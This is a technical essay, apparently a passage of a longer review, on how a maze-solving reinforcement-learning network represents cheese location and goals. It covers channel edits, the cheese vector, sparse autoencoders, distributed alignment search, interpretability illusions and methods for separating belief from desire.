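An operation that acts on each channel separately breaks this symmetry. Suppose two channels hold $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. A ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become $(a+b)/\sqrt{2} = 0$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The ReLU doesn't change these because neither is negative, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 again. The result depends on which axes the ReLU acts on, and researchers call those axes a privileged basis.

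In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three hypotheses about how networks encode information. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, the units of encoding are single neurons (here, channels). Under the linear representation hypothesis, they can be any linear subspace. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, they can also be curved arrangements that no weighted sum can pick out. They describe the evidence for privileged bases as mostly indirect (for example, unusually large activations that line up with single neurons) and cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

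The maze network's architecture only partly favours channels. The layer with the eleven channels feeds a residual group that begins with a ReLU, which acts on each channel separately, as does the pooling step before the layer. But the residual connection carries the layer's values past the ReLU. As Mini and colleagues point out, these values then enter the convolutional layer at the start of the third block, which mixes channels before any other operation acts on them. For information on this route, a weighted sum of channels is as good a unit as a single channel.

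### A code that neither channel shows

In a numerical version of the earlier case, two channels, $a$ and $b$, each respond to both the cheese and a wall. Without cheese, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is −2 when a wall is nearby, and the signs are reversed when there is no wall nearby. Cheese at a given position adds 1 to both channels.

| Maze | $a$ | $b$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
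| No cheese, no wall | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2.83 |
| Cheese, no wall | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −2.83 |
| No cheese, wall | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Cheese, wall | 3 | −1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The unit-length direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ depends only on the cheese, and the unit-length direction $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ depends only on the wall. But someone looking at either channel alone would mostly see the effect of the wall. If the four mazes are equally common, the cheese accounts for only about 6% of the variation in each channel, compared with 100% for the sum.

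Swapping activations shows the same thing. Suppose the original maze has neither cheese nor wall, and the donor has both.

- Copying in $a$ alone gives (3, 2). The cheese direction is now 3.54, a value that none of the four mazes produces.
- Copying in both channels gives (3, −1). This moves the cheese signal correctly, but it also brings along the donor's wall.
- Copying in only the cheese direction gives (−1, 3), which is exactly what the network computes with cheese and no wall.

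The last swap uses a general formula. If $h$ is the original vector of activations, $h'$ is the donor's and $v$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. The formula replaces this amount with the donor's, $v \cdot h'$, and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Here $v \cdot h$ is 0 and $v \cdot h'$ is 1.41, so the swap adds 1 to each channel.

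If the later layers use both signals, the direction in this example is both complete and specific, but no set of whole channels is. So when a search over channels has to trade completeness against specificity, the cause may be the choice of units rather than the lack of a clean representation.

A ReLU would make this code less convenient without ruling it out. After a ReLU, $a + b$ is 2 without cheese and 3 with it, instead of 0 and 2, so the cheese changes the sum by half as much. The difference $a - b$, which depended only on the wall before the ReLU, now depends on the cheese too. Training might favour codes that line up with channels for this reason, but we can't assume that it produced one.

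### The cheese vector

The cheese vector is a rival to the eleven channels that nobody chose by eye. Mini and colleagues define it over all 32,768 activations in the layer:

$$V(m, c) = A(m, c) - A(m, \varnothing)$$

Here $A(m, c)$ stands for the activations in maze $m$ with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at its starting square, and $\varnothing$ means no cheese. The team computed this vector once for each maze and subtracted it at every later step.

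At the starting square, subtracting the vector must succeed because it restores exactly the activations the network would have without cheese. Elsewhere it could fail, because the activations change as the mouse moves while the vector stays the same. The result at the decision square is therefore informative: subtracting the vector there nearly eliminated turns towards the cheese.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. If so, adding the vector would do almost nothing, as the team found, because the network can already detect the cheese. A vector computed in one maze should also work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, even if the walls differ. Mini and colleagues found an example of this. In the examples they tried, the vector worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

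The explanation is a good approximation. In two of the mazes shown, subtracting the vector changed behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese from the image, but in a third it did not. The failed addition is also weak evidence, because the mazes already contained cheese. It would be more informative to add a vector from one maze to a different maze without cheese and see whether the mouse goes to the empty square.

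The cheese vector works only near one location, so each location has its own vector, and no single direction means "cheese". But the same filters act at every position, so these vectors should be roughly shifted copies of one pattern across the 128 channels. If so, we could weight each channel by its value in that pattern and add them up. The resulting virtual channel might follow the cheese more cleanly than channel 55 does. The weights would also show how much of the pattern lies in the eleven channels rather than the other 117.

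The cheese vector has the opposite weakness to selection by eye. By construction, it includes every activation change, even a faint one, that occurs when the cheese appears while the mouse is at the starting square. But it also includes unused copies of the signal, which change with the cheese without affecting the mouse's behaviour, and these may make up much of the vector.

### One set of channels for several targets

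The maze has only one kind of object to collect, so it was reasonable to look for channels devoted to that object. A network with several targets might not have channels devoted to each one. The master's thesis from the University of Cape Town mentioned earlier, which followed up the maze work, examined this with an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game.

In Heist, the agent has to reach a gem behind up to three locks, which it opens with a blue key, then a green key, then a red key. The network uses a smaller version of the maze network's design, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and learned to solve nearly all of them.

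The author first recorded a single run of the agent in a T-shaped maze, then computed the activations at each step four times, with the blue key, green key, red key or gem at the end of the same arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, though at different average levels. If separate channels followed separate targets, different channels would have responded to each object. Each channel's four activation curves also rose and fell together as the agent moved, with an average correlation of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, two later layers.

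These correlations are less informative than they seem. The agent took the same route in all four versions, so even a channel unaffected by the target would have a correlation of 1. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. The channels' levels do differ between versions, which is better evidence that the channels carry the target's identity.

If the activation level encodes the target's identity, changing the level should change which target the agent pursues. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one target in each arm. Without edits, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze after these edits, although it more often failed to collect anything at the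 extreme values.

This edit adds the same value to every channel, which moves the activations along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so it doesn't depend on picking out particular channels. Similar offsets worked in every convolutional layer, but it was hard to predict which target a given value would produce. In an earlier layer, conv2a, adding 0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, while adding 0.40 raised collection of the gem to 12.2%. In the first layer, the best offset sent the agent to the gem half the time. Vectors like the cheese vector were much less effective here.

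The offsets seem to work because of negative activations. In many channels of conv4a, strongly negative regions follow the corridors the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around it rise to nearly zero. The average activation in channel 18 rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode. A positive offset therefore makes the start of the game look like a later stage, when the blue key is already gone, which explains the switch to the green key. The author offers only a guess as to why a negative offset favours the red key, which this account doesn't explain.

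A more natural edit supports the same account. The author set activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the targets among the arms, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. The negative values therefore seem to mark places worth visiting without encoding what is there.

The author then used backward elimination, the reverse search described earlier, to find a smaller set among the layer's 32 channels. Thirteen were enough to keep the agent out of the edited arms every time, and dropping any one of them lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Since backward elimination discards redundant channels, the other 19 may carry the same information. Still, choosing channels by their effects gives better evidence that the network uses them than choosing them by appearance. A person searching by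 eye for a bright spot that followed the blue key would have been looking for the wrong pattern.

The right unit may also change from one layer to the next. In the first layer of the Heist network, five channels each identify blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five identify red keys and three identify the gem. In conv2a and later, the information about the current target is in patterns across channels. Probes trained on a whole layer identified that target with 96.6% accuracy in conv2a and 99.3% in conv3a, but only 20% in the first layer. The low figure is odd, because the specialised channels were available to the first-layer probe. The probe may have fitted the training examples too closely, or the author may have scored the two tasks differently.

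### Sparse autoencoders

The shared channels might have an uninteresting explanation. Each could be a mixture of several cleaner signals, one for each target, like the two mixed channels in the example above. Researchers often try to separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector of activations $h$ from a list of learned directions $d_i$:

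$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $b$ is a fixed starting point, and each $f_i$, called a latent, is the amount of direction $d_i$ to add. During training, a penalty on large values of $f_i$ pushes most of them to zero, so each input uses only a few directions. This is meant to make each direction stand for one thing.

The author trained five Heist autoencoders for each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as the layer had channels. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, the agent performed about as well as before, so the autoencoders had lost little that mattered. But single latents still responded to several targets at different levels, as the channels had, so the autoencoders hadn't found a separate latent for each target.

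This makes a hidden set of target-specific directions less likely but doesn't rule it out. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions that describe the activations economically, and the rest of the network may combine them differently. If the network encodes identity as a level, one direction with a varying $f_i$ is also the most economical description, so training wouldn't favor splitting it. These autoencoders also processed each position separately, so they couldn't learn a direction that spans several positions.

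To compare channels and latents, the author also set individual channels and latents to chosen values at one location and recorded which target the agent went to. Different ranges of values in the same channel attracted the agent to different targets, and latents behaved similarly. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The author cautions that such edits exploit structure in the weights instead of imitating what the network normally does. Setting activations to zero in the cross-shaped maze is stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range.

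The thesis covers one game and one small architecture. Most of its results come from a single point in training, and the roles of particular channels changed as training continued. Its author suggests that a network with one target may develop dedicated channels, while a network with several targets uses the same channels for more than one. This is plausible, but the Heist and maze networks also differ in depth and in how many levels they trained on. The thesis does establish that a network of this general kind can navigate toward its targets without having channels that a person would label "blue key".

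### Letting an algorithm choose the direction

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that describe the activations well. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions that control behaviour. In the maze network, a researcher might apply it to the question of whether the path to the cheese goes up or right at the decision square. The search would run as follows:

1. Start with a random direction $v$ in the layer.
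2. Take pairs of mazes and use the swapping formula to copy the donor's value along $v$ into the original.
3. Check whether the mouse now turns the way the donor's cheese would require.
4. Adjust $v$ slightly to make the correct turn more likely, and repeat with more pairs.
5. Test the final direction on mazes that played no part in the search.

The method can also learn a subspace of several directions. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

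This search can find codes that tests of single components miss. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied it to the language model GPT-2 and sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. They looked for a direction that records which of the two names came first. In the layer where this information appears, they separately tested each attention head, a component that moves information between words. No head alone produced a single correct swap, so someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carried the information. The two most important heads together produced correct swaps less than 20% of the time, but a direction across the output of all the heads did so about 48% of the time.

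A direction in the maze network could be spread across many channels in the same way, with each channel's share too small to see or test alone. DAS would be a natural way to look for it. The probes in the Sokoban study give weight to any channel that correlates with the plan, whereas DAS keeps a direction only if swapping it changes the output. Even so, DAS can give a misleading answer about whether the network uses that direction.

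### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden activations. It takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number. The hidden activations are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

The network passes $x$ along through $h_3$. The activation $h_1$ also copies $x$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The activation $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero for every input.

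Suppose the original has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$, and we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ but not $h_3$.

| | Original | Donor | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Along this direction, the original has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the donor $5/\sqrt{2}$. The formula multiplies the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, by the direction and so adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Only the change to $h_2$ affects the output, raising it by 4 to 5, as if the input had been 5. The direction correlates with $x$ because of $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and it changes the output through $h_2$, which the network normally keeps constant across inputs.

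In the maze, $h_1$ might be a channel that tracks the cheese without affecting the mouse, and $h_2$ a channel that is inactive in every maze but would steer the mouse if activated. A search for directions that redirect the mouse could find a combination of the two that looks like a cheese representation, even though the network uses a different channel.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2, using the same task with names. They searched the hidden activations of an MLP, a component that processes each word separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the rest of the model. Those dimensions could hold many copies of information that the rest of the model doesn't use. They also searched the residual stream, the running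 total to which every component adds its output.

They measured what share of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above that it usually reverses.

| Where they swapped | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

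In the MLP, the direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the rest of the model ignores. Swapping the whole MLP, which includes the learned direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. They concluded that the direction activated a normally dormant pathway. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search could find an effective direction where training had left no structure.

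The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It also resembled a direction that Makelov and colleagues had found by another method, based on what the later attention heads were most sensitive to. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0.03. The researchers therefore still recommend DAS, but at bottlenecks, where information can't bypass the activations under study, and with checks that don't rely only on the final output.

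The maze layer is such a bottleneck, because everything that reaches the later layers passes through its 128 channels. This reduces the risk of a false direction but doesn't remove it, since the later layers might respond weakly or not at all to some combinations of channels. The later layers' weights are available, so researchers could check how strongly those layers respond to any direction that a search finds.

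### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations, and they show this with Makelov's small network.

The obviously faithful direction there is $(0, 0, 1)$, which picks out $h_3$. It splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If we swap 5 into 1 using only the connected part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The direction has lost 80% of its effect, so it looks illusory even though it is faithful.

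This calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is only about 0.45, whereas the swapping formula assumes a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss. The rescaled swap gives hidden activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. However, the illusory direction now passes the test too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, because there the test separated the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

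Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They consider this a failure to find any structure and see no success to explain away. They add that the measure behind the 46.7% can be large even when a swap has no important effect. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one decision. If swaps in three components each removed half of a preference, together they would reverse it.

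Both points are reasonable, and the maze network has the same measurement problem. An edit might lower the probability of going up from 60% to 51% in every maze without changing the most likely move. Whether that counts as success depends on whether one wants to know what contributes to a decision or what determines it.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that changed a model's answer about a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Wu and colleagues object that a search trained on one pair of examples finds a direction that produces one particular answer and probably does nothing else. Similarly, a direction learned from a single pair of mazes might just make the mouse turn left. Testing it with the cheese in many other places would show whether that is all it does.

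The deeper disagreement is about which units are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of their small network makes the illusory direction take over the role of $h_3$ and look like the faithful one. Calling it illusory therefore assumes that the original activations are the meaningful units. They defend this assumption for larger components because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. They also admit that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, and that the swap might disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

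### How many explanations fit?

False discoveries are already possible when a search allows directions as well as channels, and they become unavoidable when it also allows curved codes. Sutter and colleagues studied searches that can transform a layer's activations with any reversible function, however complicated, and then swap part of the result. They proved that such a search can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer can produce every possible output.

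Roughly, if every maze gives the layer a different pattern, a sufficiently complicated function could identify the maze from that pattern. It could then compute the cheese's location and output new activations that make the mouse go wherever the proposed algorithm requires. The experiment would succeed perfectly, but the function would have done the navigation itself.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models that had random weights. On the task with names, their flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They obtained the same kind of match with small trained models that can't solve the task. The proof doesn't apply if the maps must be linear, but that restriction also rules out any encoding that really is non-linear, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that simpler maps were enough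 for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests a partial remedy, because the complexity a search needs may be evidence of what the network has learned even when the search's success is not.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that even a network small enough to check exhaustively can also have several explanations. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. They also found several algorithms that matched the same network, and an algorithm could match more than one of its subspaces.

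In Makelov's small network, the directions $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular and have no activation in common. Swapping either one changes the output exactly as changing the input would, and the input contains nothing else for them to respond to. Both therefore meet the criteria of use, completeness and specificity. Once we allow any direction as a candidate, these criteria no longer identify a single direction as "the network's own representation", and we need a further condition. A sensible one is that the swap should work through activations that the network actually varies. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ fails because its swap depends on moving $h_2$ away from zero.

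Allowing only whole channels would also remove the ambiguity here, because every set of hidden activations that passes includes $h_3$. But it would also make it impossible to isolate the cheese in the example with $a$ and $b$. Grietzer and Turner selected channels by eye, so they could have missed the network's code if no single channel shows it. A learned search could have produced a code that the network never uses. Either code would redirect the mouse, so redirection alone is not enough to establish that the network uses the code.

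## Whether the channels carry a goal or only a location

Use, specificity and completeness all concern information about where the cheese is. An agent can have that information without having the cheese as its goal, since an agent that avoided cheese would also need it.

### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues' online post described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked in the comments why it wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change the mouse's model of the cheese's location, and channel 55 changes in just this way.

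Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place that follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so editing the channel edits the motivation. He added that every motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't look like motivation, and that people will find this strange at first.

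Turner is right that no single activation will look like a desire, but his definition of motivation is very broad. The computation that attracts the mouse to the cheese starts with the filters that pick out yellow pixels, so those filters also count as part of the motivation. Channel 55 is motivational by this definition, but the definition doesn't distinguish its role from that of a yellow detector.

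Grietzer's more specific reason was that channels such as 42 and 88 may each encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, we could learn from the channels' effects something about when the mouse pursues the cheese, as well as where the cheese is. This fits shard theory, the framework behind the project, which holds that a trained agent has several goals that are active in different contexts and consist of small, separately editable circuits. But the team did not work out what the conditions are. Grietzer also called each channel a "perceptual gate", which suggests that the conditions may be determined in the later layers that take the channel as input.

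A commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations and that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese redirects it. But the commenter objected that if an agent is intelligent and makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would make it, for example, put red balls in a blue basket. Someone would have to find a new false belief for each situation. The commenter reserved the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow this kind of control, such as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are. The team agreed, and said it was more interested in how training produces motivations than in controlling advanced agents this way.

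The exchange suggests that editing the mouse's belief about location should change how it treats one place, while editing its desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The cheese vector behaves like an edit to a belief, because it made the mouse ignore the cheese only when the cheese was near one location.

### The pixel argument

Another reader thought that subtracting the cheese vector works because the mouse stops seeing the cheese, and supported this with a thought experiment. If we calculated the cheese vector from the image's pixels instead of from a middle layer, subtracting it would erase the cheese from the picture, and the mouse would behave as if there were no cheese.

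The same reasoning applies to retargeting. If we paint the cheese on a different square, the mouse tends to go there. But the pixels are the network's input and can't contain its goal. So an edit that redirects the mouse doesn't by itself show that we edited a goal.

A simple model shows why. Let $b(x)$ be the strength of the network's signal that there is cheese at $x$, and let $d$ be how strongly cheese attracts the mouse. The pull towards $x$ is then

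$$\text{pull}(x) = d \times b(x)$$

If $b(x)$ is 0.6 and $d$ is 2, the pull is 1.2. Doubling either number raises the pull to 2.4, so an experimenter who only makes a signal stronger can't tell which of the two has changed. Moving the peak of $b$ to another square moves the pull there without changing $d$. Setting $d$ to zero removes the pull wherever the cheese is, and making $d$ negative causes the mouse to avoid the cheese. Retargeting shows that the eleven channels contribute to something like $b$, but not whether they also contribute to $d$.

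The reader predicted that the subtraction would work at almost any layer, and that the network starts planning moves at the layer where the subtraction stops working. The second prediction is doubtful because the team calculated the cheese vector with the mouse at its starting square. In a later layer whose activations depend more on the mouse's position, the vector could fail simply because the mouse has moved.

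### Cheese that the mouse ignores

The mouse sometimes passes the cheese by, so we can compare the eleven channels in mazes where it pursues the cheese and mazes where it doesn't. If their peaks are equally high in both, the channels carry the cheese's location, and something else determines whether the mouse goes there. If the peaks are lower when the mouse ignores the cheese, the channels carry something closer to pursuit.

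The resampling and retargeting experiments give some indirect evidence, though they don't include this comparison. In the retargeting experiments, the team wrote the same value into a channel for every target, yet the mouse went to some targets much more readily than others. A team member guessed, without running the statistics, that edits to about eleven activations would redirect the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. The edited value can't explain this difference, so the difference must come from the later layers or the other channels. When Mini and colleagues copied in the channels' activations from a maze with cheese far from the training region, the mouse ignored that location, as it often ignores real cheese there.

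Both results suggest that the eleven channels carry a location and that other parts of the network determine whether the mouse goes there. The evidence is moderate because the natural peaks might also vary with whether the mouse is pursuing that location, and an edit that writes in a fixed value would hide this variation.

An activation in this layer depends on a region of 45 by 45 pixels, assuming that the network's filters and pooling windows are three positions wide, as in the standard IMPALA design. In a full-size maze, that region extends about nine squares in each direction, so the peak at the cheese can't depend on whether a mouse twenty squares away is coming towards it. It could still depend on nearby walls or a nearby mouse.

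#### What the distances predict

Three distances in the maze partly predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese. Mini and colleagues infer from this that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, instead of choosing between them at random.

In its first analysis, in the online post, the team fitted a model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. The model used four distances and predicted 83.3% of outcomes correctly, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

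| Distance | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 |
| Decision square to top-right corner, straight line | +1.326 |

A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as the distance grows. The cheese's distance from the corner had the strongest effect. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way to get cheese near the corner, but in another it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

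The positive coefficient surprised the team. One reader suggested that a distant corner takes more effort to reach, which makes the cheese relatively more attractive. That would fit two competing goals, but after further analysis the team concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact and dropped the variable. The other three coefficients are more reliable. In regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign, and the cheese's distance from the corner changed sign only a few times. But in a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not predict the outcome in some regressions.

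Mini and colleagues take the effect of that distance as evidence that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, but it could also reflect a failure of perception. Convolutional layers pass information across the grid in short steps, so the signal from distant cheese may be weak by the time it reaches the part of the grid around the mouse. The mouse might then walk past the cheese because the later layers have lost some of the information about its location. The regression can't distinguish this from a case in which the network represents the cheese clearly but has a stronger tendency to steer the mouse to the corner.

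The proposed comparison of peaks is ambiguous in the same way. The mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner, but cheese never appeared there in training, so a low peak might only mean that the filters detect it less reliably there. A fair comparison would keep the cheese and the walls around it in place and vary the rest of the maze.

### The pull of the corner

If the mouse has a second goal, it is probably the top-right corner. One comment on the post points out that going to the corner would not have been the best policy even in training. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, so a mouse that reached the corner might still have missed it. The tendency to go there therefore differs from what the designers rewarded.

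Turner found a way to strengthen it. He took a maze in which the mouse could not reach the top of the image and opened a path to the image's top-right corner. He left the mouse and cheese where they were, ran the network on both versions, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. The result is the "top-right vector", which covers the same layer as the cheese vector.

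Adding the top-right vector often sends the mouse to the top-right corner, even in some mazes where it would otherwise go to neither the corner nor the cheese. In one maze, adding half the vector had little effect, adding all of it had a strong effect, and adding twenty times the vector ruined the mouse's navigation. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes. Turner also combined this vector with the cheese vector and found that their effects roughly add up, so the combination can make the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner more strongly.

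This suggests that attraction to the corner depends partly on activations outside the eleven channels. The cheese is in the same place in both versions of the maze, so channels that depended only on the cheese would contribute nothing to the vector. The resampling results show that the eleven channels also respond to other things, so they may contribute something. Turner added the whole vector at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute.

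The objection about beliefs applies here too. The two mazes differ in their walls, so the vector may signal to later layers that there is an open path to a certain place, instead of strengthening the mouse's preference for the corner. This reading fits one of Turner's examples, in which he added the vector from a small maze in a larger one and the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. If the program centres small mazes in the image, the small maze's corner would be roughly there. The vector would then represent a position in the image rather than a general preference for corners.

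This reading could also explain why subtracting the vector does almost nothing, a result that puzzled Turner. The original maze doesn't contain the extra path, so there is nothing for the subtraction to hide.

### Directions in the last convolutional layer

The study that found channel 121, the "go up" channel, also shows what happens to information about the cheese's location later in the network. It looked at mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and a direction channel was highly active, 1,000 with the cheese inside the training region and 1,000 with it outside.

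Channel 73 is a "go right" channel. With the cheese inside the training region, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of these mazes, and the mouse's most likely move was right in all of those. With the cheese outside the region, that path led right in only 33%, but the mouse's most likely move was still right in 98%. In most of the other mazes it was on its way to the corner. Channel 121 showed the same pattern, with the mouse going up in about 95% of mazes when the cheese was outside the region.

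These channels therefore follow the mouse's next move, whether it leads to the cheese or the corner. On the training mazes, they would have looked like channels for the direction to the cheese. The author notes a possible confound, since decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and corner when the cheese is in the training region.

The choice between the cheese and the corner seems to be largely made by the last convolutional layer, because the channels there already favour one direction. The eleven channels are seven convolutional layers earlier and mainly carry a location. The layers in between are a reasonable place to look for activations that represent what the mouse is pursuing, separately from where things are and which way to move. But the network may have no stage that represents this. The study's author suggests that many components each favour a particular move and that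 the final layers add up their contributions.

### What a fuller goal representation would need

A 2023 research agenda on detecting the objectives of AI systems defines an objective as whatever criterion an agent uses internally to choose between actions so that it reaches its target outcome. In a thermostat, the criterion is the stored temperature that the device compares with the current one, and in a chess program, it is the function that scores positions.

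On this account, the criterion has a part that changes with the situation, which is where the cheese is now, and a part that stays the same, which makes the mouse approach cheese rather than walls or empty squares. The eleven channels could supply the cheese's location. They are like the thermostat's reading of the room, which it needs in order to act but which doesn't determine its target temperature.

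The methods used to find the channels could not have revealed a constant preference for cheese, the fixed part of the goal. Grietzer and Turner looked for patterns that moved with the cheese, and a constant preference would not move. The cheese vector would also miss it, because subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese cancels anything present in both. Since the maze network has no memory and only one rewarded object, training could have built the preference into the weights that connect the eleven channels to the moves, in which case it might not be in the activations at all.

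The channels can still be evidence about the goal. The researchers behind the agenda trained probes to find the cheese's location in the activations of three networks: one that pursues cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, the probes did best on the cheese-seeking network. When the researchers added a red gem to the mazes, the cheese-seeking network retained about as much information about the gem's location as the random network. The object whose location a network retains may therefore indicate what it pursues.

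But a network trained to avoid cheese would also have to track it, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a network from one trained to reach cheese. The method also couldn't detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all the networks contained information about where that corner was.

### Editing belief and desire separately

To separate belief from desire, we need edits whose effects differ depending on which one they change. Suppose the maze contains cheese and a gem. Changing the network's belief about where the cheese is should change the mouse's destination only if the mouse is pursuing the cheese. Changing its preference from the cheese to the gem should send the mouse to the gem without changing the network's record of either location.

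The Heist agent comes close to showing that the channels carry a goal. A uniform offset sent it to the green key instead of the blue one, which looks like a change of desire because a uniform change can't encode a new location. But if the offset works by imitating a later stage of the game, the network may have a false belief that the blue key has already been collected.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by building the separation into the network. The network predicts where simulated pedestrians will go among 24 destinations of six types, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian first picks a type according to its preferences, then a destination of that type that it believes is open. All the destinations are open, but some pedestrians falsely believe that up to five are closed.

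The network has separate sets of outputs for the pedestrian's desires and beliefs. During training, the researchers supplied the correct values for both. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two sets and a summary of the pedestrian's current path, so an experimenter can change a desire or a belief without changing the rest.

The researchers made both kinds of edit halfway along the path. To change a desire, they substituted the preferences of someone who wanted another type of destination. These preferences came either from an average of the network's own estimates or from a profile written by hand. To change a belief, they marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other destinations of the same type as open.

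| Edit | What the table measures | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, handwritten profile | Probability of the new type | +34 points | +33 points |
| Desire, averaged profile | Probability of the new type | +15 points | +14 points |
| Belief, destination closed | Probability of that destination | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |

The desire and belief edits both had effects in the expected direction, but the effects were large for desire and very small for belief. For familiar pedestrians, the evidence for the belief effect became borderline once the researchers accounted for repeated observations of the same individuals. A version of the network without the belief outputs predicted destinations about as well as the full version, so even a component explicitly labelled "belief" in training had little influence on the result. Doering and colleagues attribute this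 partly to the small number of false beliefs in the data.

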